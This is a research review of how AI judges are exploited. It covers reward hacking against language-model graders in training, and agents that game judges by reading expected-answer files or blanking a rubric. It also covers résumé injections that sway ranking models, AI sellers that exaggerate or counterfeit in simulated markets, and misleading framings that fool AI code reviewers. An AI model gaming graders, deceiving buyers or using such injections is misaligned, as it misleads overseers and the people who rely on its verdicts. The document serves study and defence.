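The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without seeing the clean score or knowing the bias. It identified when exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six. A compliment at the end of one answer looks harmless, and it becomes suspicious only when you see that it is more common in late answers than in early ones.

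CHERRL is simpler than real training, with one small model and one strong bias at a time. The clean score also comes from a language model, so the trained model may have exploited that judge's natural biases as well, and this would have counted as improvement.

### Predicting the first loophole

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a paper from November 2026, tried to predict exploitation before training, using flaws that judges already have. Their judges check whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference answer. Some of these judges accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, and the researchers used 14 known patterns of this kind, ranging from meaningless text to unsupported claims of correctness. For each pattern they calculated its exposure:

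exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

The expected number of undeserved rewards from a pattern per step at the start of training is the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share of answers containing the pattern and the rate at which it fools the judge. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about six undeserved rewards. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time produces less than one. The model is therefore more likely to learn the first pattern, even though the second looks more worrying when only the judge is tested.

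The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges in 36 main runs of 300 steps each. The model rarely produced the patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on examples containing them. They varied each pattern's share of the examples between 0.3% and 4%, independently of how easily the pattern fooled the judges. They recorded exploitation when the rate of wrong answers that used a pattern and got past the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

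Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that best fooled the judge came first in only six of them, and the pattern the model produced most often came first in only two. Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten further runs before starting them. In six, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of it, and all six predictions were right. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one pattern, and three predictions were right. Rejecting the pattern that had come first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the model exploited another pattern instead.

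A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. One judge that was right 97.9% of the time was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from was right 93.3% of the time and was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge graded ordinary answers better but also accepted the two most relevant empty patterns more often.

All the exploitation happened on problems that the model usually got wrong. On these problems, an accepted empty answer may be the only one in its group of eight to earn a reward. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, as it did on hard problems, and 0.7 when it accepts 65%, as it did on easy ones. This fits the theoretical worry that weak contestants have the most reason to exploit a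 judge.

The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the loopholes. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained these patterns, and without them the model never exploited a judge. The experiment shows which available loophole a model will exploit first, but not whether it would find one on its own. A larger model might find patterns outside the 14. Some newer judges have fewer of these flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still accepted one pattern on 85% of problems, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

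### Agents that rewrite their own prompts

A system can learn to exploit a judge even if its parameters never change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running self-improving agents, mostly for contract review. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the version that scores best. This method is closer than GRPO to what an outside contestant does.

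In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The system found that the judge favored certain vocabulary and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation used it. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects in contracts.

Other failures came from the software around the judge. Some agents found files with the expected answers and scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. In another case, a system meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a 3 for everything. The 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

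The work on that code judge also shows how misleading a small test set can be. After being tuned on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human experts 80% of the time, but exact agreement fell to 51.9% on the full suite of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched only about 41% of the others. Some of the drop may come from the labels rather than from overfitting, because senior engineers had scored only those 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had labeled the other 39.

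Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric didn't improve agreement on the full suite, which fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after. That is a gain of five directories out of 54 in a single run, so other operators should test the change before relying on it.

Most of Wahi's test suites had fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and outsiders can't rerun the private systems. The report shows that these failures happen in real use, but not how often.

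### Remedies during training

The most obvious remedy is a better judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, the decline in overall quality on a 7-point scale shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points for medical answers and from 1.65 to 0.31 for science. Quality still declined because the rubrics were incomplete.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to fix the rubric before training starts. In their system, RubricArmor, one model looks for a poor answer that would still earn full marks. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves. The cycle runs up to seven times.

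The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% with the best competing rubrics.

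This is good evidence that the rubrics improved but only indirect evidence that they prevent reward hacking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the advantage holds after adjusting for length and style, which models often exploit. They don't compare the training judge's score with a more trusted one throughout training, so a late decline like the one in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments could have gone unnoticed. RubricArmor also relies on language models to decide what counts as a defect.

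Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the rubric unchanged but randomly ignore some of its criteria at each step. All answers to the same question face the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. Dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score for Qwen3-8B over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Dropping 60% on medical questions scored slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

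Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, Sonnet's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one training run. When the researchers repeated a run with Qwen3-4B on medical questions, the first attempt scored 26.2% and the second 23.1%, about the same as the 23.2% scored by the model trained with all the criteria.

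Stopping early would have worked better than dropping criteria. Without any remedy, the science model scored 67.5% near step 200, well above the roughly 53% that the protected models reached at step 600. But it is hard to know when to stop if a trusted judge is too expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a promising signal in the model itself. They have the model answer with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training succeeds. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

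Other checks don't rely on a language model's judgment. In mathematics, a program can often compare the final answer with the reference. The program that Lyu and colleagues used to detect wrong answers agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. Contract review has no such program, so Wahi uses fixed rules that a language-model reviewer can't override. The rules limit how much a revision may change and reject it if it breaks the output format or tells the agent to read files. The system also reverses any revision that lowers the pass rate. Some test suites include a case that an agent can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score reveals it.

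These checks caught 13 problems in about 50 rounds of revision. In six of those cases, the reviewer had approved a revision that made the agent worse, and one such revision cut its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total slightly overstates what the checks caught, because it includes the blank rubric, which the software accepted and a person later noticed. The checks would probably not catch the vocabulary trick, because it broke no rules and raised the pass rate. It would also raise the pass rate on new cases scored by the same judge.

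### Contestants who see few scores

In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern had earned 234 to 804 rewards before exploitation registered, and a full run included 76,800 scored answers. A job applicant can't learn this way from a single résumé, but a company that writes résumés for thousands of applicants and finds out who gets interviews would come closer.

Wahi's system needed much less feedback because it could reason about the verdicts instead of waiting to produce a high-scoring answer by chance. Runs usually took about five rounds, and the suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, so it probably discovered which words the judge rewarded from about a hundred verdicts. An autonomous agent that can resubmit its work and read the judge's objections might do the same. But Wahi's system also saw exactly which cases had failed, information that most contestants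 don't get.

A contestant who sees no scores can still practice on a substitute judge. It is hard to tell from these experiments how well that would work, because they count a trick as exploitation only when it fools the training judge but not the more trusted one. A trick that fools both looks like genuine improvement, so the experiments can't count the tricks that would be most useful to a contestant.

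The exception is the comparison with and without a rubric. The panel played no part in the training, yet it preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric. A contestant who knows the rubric can therefore probably gain by covering every item at length, whichever strong model is judging. Weaker evidence suggests that a bias learned from one judge can also raise scores from another. Wang and colleagues trained one model on instructions with a bonus for self-praise and another without the bonus. The model trained with the bonus followed instructions much worse, but it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, on a benchmark where a different language model compares answers. When the models were trained on health questions instead, the bonus lowered the score on that benchmark.

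Contestants may also benefit from exploitation they had no part in. Developers now use rubrics and a language-model judge as standard practice in the final stage of training a language model, so an applicant who uses a commercial chatbot may get text with features that judges learned to reward or failed to penalize. None of these experiments tested this, but it could be one reason judges preferred AI-written résumé summaries to human ones.

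## Simulations with many contestants: hiring pools, markets and auctions

Most of the experiments so far change one submission and keep its rivals the same. In a hiring round or a market, several contestants may adapt at once, and simulations can show how that changes the results.

If researchers write the manipulative text in a simulation themselves, the results show what the judge would reward but not whether contestants would try it. To test whether they would, researchers have to give contestants only a goal, such as being chosen more often, or train them on the judge's choices.

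### Ten résumés for one job

Baxi and colleagues wrote the manipulative text themselves. They had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten made-up résumés for an IT support job that required five years of experience. In the equal pool, every candidate had exactly five years. In the unequal pool, half the candidates had ten years and half had five. The researchers then added one sentence to one or more résumés. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the judge to favor them, and it never added a qualification. They shuffled the résumés every round and ran 100 rounds with one altered résumé and 30 with several.

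Their main measure is rank gain:

rank gain = rank without the added text − rank with it

A résumé that moves from sixth place to second has a rank gain of 4. The table shows the average gain for a single altered résumé and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which it rose.

| Altered résumé | Added text | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | Praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
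| Equal pool | Instruction | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Unequal pool, 10 years | Praise | 1.5 (59%) | 0.1 (14%) |
| Unequal pool, 10 years | Instruction | 2.0 (79%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Unequal pool, 5 years | Praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| Unequal pool, 5 years | Instruction | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The average place among ten is 5.5, so a résumé that always moved to first would gain 4.5 places on average. It would rise in 90% of rounds, because it would already be first in the other 10%. DeepSeek's results in the equal pool are close to both limits, so a single sentence nearly always put the candidate at or near the top.

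GPT-4o-mini's average gain of 0.6 places from praise is misleading because praise usually did nothing and occasionally moved a candidate from the bottom of the list to the top. Praise helped in only 7% of rounds, so the gains in those rounds must have averaged at least 8.6 places, close to the maximum of nine.

In the unequal pool, the stronger candidates gained less, partly because they had less room to rise. If the judge initially ranks all five of them ahead of the others, they start in third place on average and can gain at most two places. The weaker candidates start in eighth place on average and can gain two places without passing a stronger candidate. With a planted instruction, DeepSeek moved them up 6.5 places, to an average rank of about 1.5. Weaker candidates thus routinely passed stronger ones with this model and this text, although Baxi and colleagues describe such overtaking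 as occasional and associate it with candidates near a decision threshold.

Praise probably works like a bonus added to the candidate's score, so a weaker candidate overtakes a stronger one only if the bonus exceeds the difference in quality. An instruction can do more, because a judge that follows it ignores the stronger candidate's extra five years of experience. This fits DeepSeek's results, in which praise lifted the weaker candidates in 41% of rounds and an instruction in 93%. All the candidates met the job's minimum requirement, so the employer would still have hired someone qualified, but often not the most experienced person.

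### When more candidates plant text

The gains shrank as more candidates planted text in their résumés. With DeepSeek, almost none of the altered résumés moved up once about 80% of the pool had the text. GPT-4o-mini hardly reacted to praise, however many candidates used it, but its response to instructions declined in the same way.

Much of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose that k of ten equal candidates plant text and the judge puts all of them at the top. Their average rank is then (k + 1)/2, which gives

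average gain = 5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

If planted text completely fools a judge ranking ten candidates, a lone candidate who uses it gains 4.5 places on average, five candidates gain 2.5 places each, and ten gain nothing. DeepSeek's success rate fell faster than this as more candidates planted text. With eight of the ten planting it, a completely fooled judge would still raise more than half of them, so DeepSeek probably gave the text less weight when most résumés contained it.

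Candidates can have just as much reason to plant text when more of their rivals do it, even though each gains less. In the same example, a candidate who stays honest while k − 1 others plant text drops (k − 1)/2 places on average. Planting text therefore leaves that candidate 4.5 places higher on average than staying honest would, however many others do it. Baxi and colleagues compare each altered résumé with a pool in which nobody plants text and don't measure how far honest candidates fall, so their experiment can't show whether this incentive lasts in practice as more candidates plant text.

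Earlier evidence suggests that it does. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) asked the AI search services Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products while some of the sellers' web pages carried manipulative text. An honest seller did better by starting to manipulate, however many others already did. But when all the sellers manipulated, the services recommended their products less often than when none did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In a similar test with plugins (add-on tools for a chatbot), Claude responded to several manipulators by recommending only a neutral source or nothing, which a judge that has to produce a complete ranking can't do.

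The size of the effects in the hiring experiment probably doesn't carry over to current judges. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was one of the easiest models to manipulate in the study of paper reviewers. The arithmetic, however, applies to any ranking, including the simulated shortlists in which half the résumés had summaries written by the judge's own model.

### Magentic Marketplace

Contestants in a market can answer questions, set prices and decide when to make an offer, as well as write descriptions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

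The customer's agent tries to maximize

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music. Getting both is worth $22, so paying $10 gives a utility of 12, while paying $10 for the dish in a restaurant without music gives −10. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities. Because the researchers know what every customer wants, they can calculate the best possible choices, which nobody can do for a pool of real résumés.

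When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to maximum welfare. With ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 lowered welfare by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

Bansal and colleagues then planted manipulative text in business descriptions. They tested false credentials, false claims of popularity, alarming claims about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger prompt injection, with an honest description as the control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulation, although the stronger injection won an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments from Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every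 payment to the business with the prompt injection. All three also paid more to businesses that used the other tactics, and the two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were especially vulnerable to false credentials and claims of popularity.

The resistant models may have had an easier task than a hiring judge does. Customers in this market care only about items, amenities and price, so an agent can ignore every credential without making a worse choice, which an employer's judge can't do.

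### The advantage of the first offer

Every model in Magentic Marketplace strongly favored the first offer it received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time and third offers rarely did, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, an advantage of only 4.5-fold. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

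Accepting the first satisfactory offer hurts a customer only when a later offer would have been better, such as a lower price from a slower business. Contestants rarely choose their position in a judge's prompt, but a business can choose how quickly it replies. If customers' agents accept the first satisfactory offer, a business may profit more from investing in speed than from improving its product.

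An operator could remove this advantage by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them to the agent together. In a separate test that listed three identical businesses as search results, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. But Qwen3-4B chose the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors, so a deadline might not help with every model.

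The bias toward early options was still a concern in late 2026. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model has shown that it doesn't simply take the first offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers were strongly biased toward early options.

### Sellers told only to get chosen

The agents in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from earlier deals, and its researchers wrote the manipulative text themselves. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets the sellers write their own. It has two markets, one for tools that retrieve data from Amazon and one for tools that retrieve it from Instagram, each with ten real software tools. Before the markets opened, the team ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 fields, such as price or rating, it returned. This gave them 360 questions per platform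 and showed which tools could answer each one.

For each question, a buying agent read descriptions of up to 300 characters and chose one of the ten tools, so it acted as a listwise judge. Each tool had a selling agent that had seen one example of the tool's output. The seller could also see every rival's description and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller's only instruction was to get selected more often, and the prompt mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration. Sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of the 19 rounds.

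Tang and colleagues tested five models as sellers, and all five came to write descriptions that overstated what the tools delivered. The original descriptions on Amazon listed an average of 0.4 fields that the tool usually failed to return. This rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the seller models and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of what the Gemini sellers claimed was missing from the example they had seen, so they had evidence against their own claims.

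The exaggeration also changed which tools buyers chose. The table shows how often they chose the most capable tool, averaged over two buying agents.

| Seller model | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (original descriptions) | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

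These averages can hide large differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, the best tool won 90% of one buyer's choices and 8% of the other's.

With every seller model except Gemini, the best tools lost business to other capable tools, and buyers' success rate ended at most seven percentage points below where it started. With Gemini, buyers' success rate fell from 88–89% to 29–31% on Amazon, where a random choice would succeed 28% of the time, and from 74–80% to 40% on Instagram.

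The Gemini sellers had copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. In one round, six descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. Other tests had found very little order bias in the newest general-purpose models, but those judges had different answers to compare. Position may still decide the result when the text gives the judge no other basis for choosing.

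This is close to what economists predict for "cheap talk", meaning claims that anyone can make freely and that the listener can't check. If every seller makes whatever claim attracts buyers, buyers learn nothing from the claims. The theory doesn't explain why four of the five models held back, which probably reflects how their developers trained them. The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking them to claim only what their tools returned, but a vendor who writes the prompt has little reason to include that sentence.

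The Gemini sellers did all this without training or memory. Each round started a new session, and only the descriptions on display and how often buyers had chosen each one carried over. But the buyers had no memory either, and they saw no ratings or vendor names. In a real market, buyers might abandon a tool after it failed, so the loss would probably be smaller.

### Ratings, deposits and inspections

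Agents can also exploit ratings. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. The platform set the prices, and each seller privately chose a product's quality and separately chose what quality to advertise. A seller earned $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product, $1 from honestly selling a low-quality one, and $6 from selling a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, which appeared with a delay.

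Nobody told the sellers to deceive, but an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run were of counterfeit goods. When the researchers probed the sellers' intentions, they found that every seller planned to exploit the end of the simulation, when bad ratings could no longer hurt. The probes may have suggested the idea to some sellers, so the counterfeit sales are stronger evidence of deception than the plans.

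Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a false claim with a deposit earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product once p exceeds 25%. With deposits available, counterfeits fell to 14 out of 462 sales, and both buyers and sellers were better off on average. Deposits made little difference when the researchers simulated a price war. Counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without. Each condition had only five runs, and the results varied widely from run to run.

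In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared unprompted and instructed misconduct in a simulated second-hand market of 100 agents that both buy and sell. After 30 simulated days, they had one of five models control 20 of the agents for another week, with ordinary instructions, deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully.

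With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. This looks more like carelessness than persuasion. Across all the runs, the five models tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times, but tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer 71 times. Deadlines raised the number of double promises to 107.

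The orders to exploit others raised the share of bad deals to 33.4%, but models differed greatly. GPT-5.4's share rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly because agents sold items they never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings as if every buyer who inspected an item refused a bad one. The advantage almost disappeared, with exploitative sellers earning $18.18 and ordinary ones $17.65.

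Dishonesty can also spread between agents. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Petersson and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses and classified 12.6% of them as misaligned, though nobody had tried to provoke this. Receiving a misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65. The agents were writing to other traders, not to a judge, so these results provide little evidence about whether dishonesty wins contests.

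Some simulations assume that lying attracts buyers. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes, so an invented attribute always makes a listing more appealing in the short term. This setup is suitable for testing penalties, but it can't show how often real buying agents reward a lie.

### Contestants trained on a judge's choices

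*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained contestants on the choices of simulated customers. Two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers, all run on GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between the pitches in each pair. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch the majority preferred. In another version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

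After training with either method, Llama's pitches won about 56% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41% with the simpler method and to 2.60% with the other. The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler method and the deception figure from the other. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

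Deception doesn't seem to explain the gain in sales. With the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, yet it won only half of its comparisons. Llama probably learned mostly to write more persuasively. In a similar experiment with social media posts, disinformation became more common in Qwen's posts and less common in Llama's, so training on an audience's choices doesn't always make a model less truthful.

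People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), about the same margin as with the simulated customers. A contestant who can't query the real judge can therefore sometimes gain by practicing on a simulated one, at least when both respond to the same qualities.

### Auctions and procurement

In most auction simulations with language models, bidders have no judge to persuade. They submit numbers, and fixed rules determine the winner. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), for example, test whether models bid sensibly in standard formats such as the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

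*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested bids that combine product features with a price, as many procurement bids do. A language model competed against three simple programs for 24 simulated customers, each of whom chose the offer with the highest value minus price. This formula counts each feature at exactly what the customer thinks it is worth, so a flattering description would have no effect. Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most of the models tested, at $2,976, but this was less than a third of what was possible with perfect hindsight. Gemini 3.1 Pro won more often but earned less because it charged too little.

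In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), twenty models bid for stock in an auction and then resold it with a slogan. A program, rather than a model, scored how well each slogan matched a description of each buyer's personality. A closer match made the buyer more likely to notice the seller, and the buyer then chose the lowest price among the sellers it had noticed. The models' average match scores ranged only from 0.64 to 0.69, while their profits ranged from a small loss to 36,589, so bidding and pricing probably mattered much more than the slogans.

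Other simulations use a model's judgment for something besides choosing the winner. *ProcureGym* (2026) simulates China's national drug procurement and has a language model rate the bidders' reasoning. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), an assessor model scores each agent's relevance to a task from 0 to 10, and the agents use these scores to calculate their bids. The clients in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) choose freelancers by price and reputation.

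Few simulations have a language model judge the bids themselves. The closest is *Diagon* (2026), in which contractors submit a private price and a written proposal and another agent selects the winner, so a contractor may win because of the price, the proposal or both. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents describe their abilities, and an auditing model checks each statement against the bidder's private profile. The paper concludes that deception wins when agents evolve.

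To apply scoring-auction theory, a buyer would need to know how much extra a supplier can charge when its proposal appeals to the judge. *A Cue's Hidden Price* offers a way to measure this by expressing a marketing cue's effect on an AI shopper as the price premium the cue can offset. If a style of writing offset a 5% premium in procurement, a supplier could charge up to $100,000 more on a $2 million contract and be just as likely to win. The measure also depends on how much weight the judge gives to price, since even a weak cue can offset a large premium if that weight is small. The paper found that different models partly share the same responses to cues, so a supplier might benefit without knowing which model the buyer uses.

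## Tests on automated code review

Code review gives researchers a firmer standard than comparing résumés or proposals, where reasonable people can disagree about which is better. The author's description of a change doesn't affect whether the code has a security flaw. If a reviewer calls the same code safe under one description and vulnerable under another, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

### What the reviewer sees and what its verdict does

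Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, a request that the project's maintainers merge it. The main part is the diff, a list of the lines added and removed. The author also supplies a title, a description, a message for each commit (a saved step in the work) and comments inside the code. This text explains the author's intent, which may not be obvious from the diff (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Agrees Too Much*). Besides reading the pull request, some AI reviewers search the rest of the project, its history and the web.

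The reviewing model often receives the author's explanation together with the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PR-Agent, an open-source review tool, puts the pull request's title, branch name and description in the same message as the diff.

The project's settings determine what effect the verdict has. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, the AI reviewer Copilot only comments by default, and its review doesn't count toward the approvals a project requires. GitHub announced in September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that projects can change this so that Copilot's approval counts the same as a colleague's. The approval lapses if the author adds new commits, which prevents them from getting harmless code approved and then swapping in something else.

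A project may also require human review, automated tests or static analysis, which scans code for known kinds of error without running it. These checks can still catch problems that a misled AI reviewer misses. The danger is greatest in projects that automatically merge whatever the AI approves.

### Telling models that code is safe

Alexopoulos and colleagues first tested how much a model's verdict depends on how the prompt describes the code. They took 250 real vulnerabilities from open-source projects, each with the affected file before and after the fix. After they dropped three unusable files, 497 remained. Six models assessed every file under five framings, for 14,910 queries in total. One framing was neutral. The others hinted at a flaw, asserted a specific type of flaw, hinted that the code was secure, or asserted that it had no flaw of that type.

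The table shows how often each model flagged the vulnerable files (its detection rate) and the fixed files, under the neutral prompt and under the firm assertion of safety.

| Model | Vulnerable, neutral | Vulnerable, "safe" | Fixed, neutral | Fixed, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
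| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to flagging nine. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 percentage points, the only drop in the group that wasn't statistically significant. Suggesting that the code had a flaw made little difference to most models because they already flagged nearly everything.

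The high detection rates are less impressive than they look because, with the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged fixed files almost as often as vulnerable ones. Its verdict was therefore almost no evidence of whether the flaw was present. The task is hard because the median file has 707 lines and the median fix changes only five. A model that judges code by its general appearance will flag both versions.

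The researchers checked 240 of the flags on fixed files by hand and found that about a quarter identified other, real bugs. The other 181 flags were wrong, mostly because the model overlooked an existing safeguard or made a false claim about what the code does. For Opus 4.5, 57.5% of the checked flags identified real bugs, so the table especially overstates its false alarms.

When the models flagged a vulnerable file, they often gave the wrong reason. With the neutral prompt, 54.0% of Opus 4.5's detections and 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's identified the actual vulnerability. With the assertion of safety, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus identified the real flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files with the neutral prompt and 55% with the assertion of safety, and Sonnet in about 41% and 44%. For these two models, the assertion mostly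 removed flags that had the wrong explanation. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, identified only eight real flaws after the assertion.

An attacker gains even when flags with bad explanations disappear, because those flags can still stop a merge. But such flags are unreliable protection, since maintainers who investigate the complaint and find it baseless may merge the change anyway.

The experiment put the reassurance in the task prompt, which an operator normally controls. A model has more reason to believe its operator than to believe a code change's author, so these results don't show how much the author's own description would affect the review.

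### Why detection and false alarms move together

Shahriar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the code the same and varied the author's reputation, the way the prompt framed the task, or the result of an earlier security check. The main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and a harmless counterpart for each.

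The framing of the task had the largest effect. Detection rates differed by an average of 33.2% between the reassuring and alarming versions, relative to each model's normal detection rate. The earlier result made a difference of 23.5% and the author's reputation 18.4%. All eight models detected more flaws with the alarming version, but some reacted to the other cues in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2, for example, detected more flaws when the prompt attributed the code to a security expert.

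False alarms rose and fell with detection for every cue. On average, a cue that raised detection by 10 points also raised false alarms by about 9.9 points. Precision, the share of flags that fell on vulnerable code, stayed between 49% and 55%, and random flagging would have given 50%. The cues changed how readily the models flagged code but didn't make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable samples only when a cue indicated that an expert had written them, and it clearly identified the real flaw in two of the nine.

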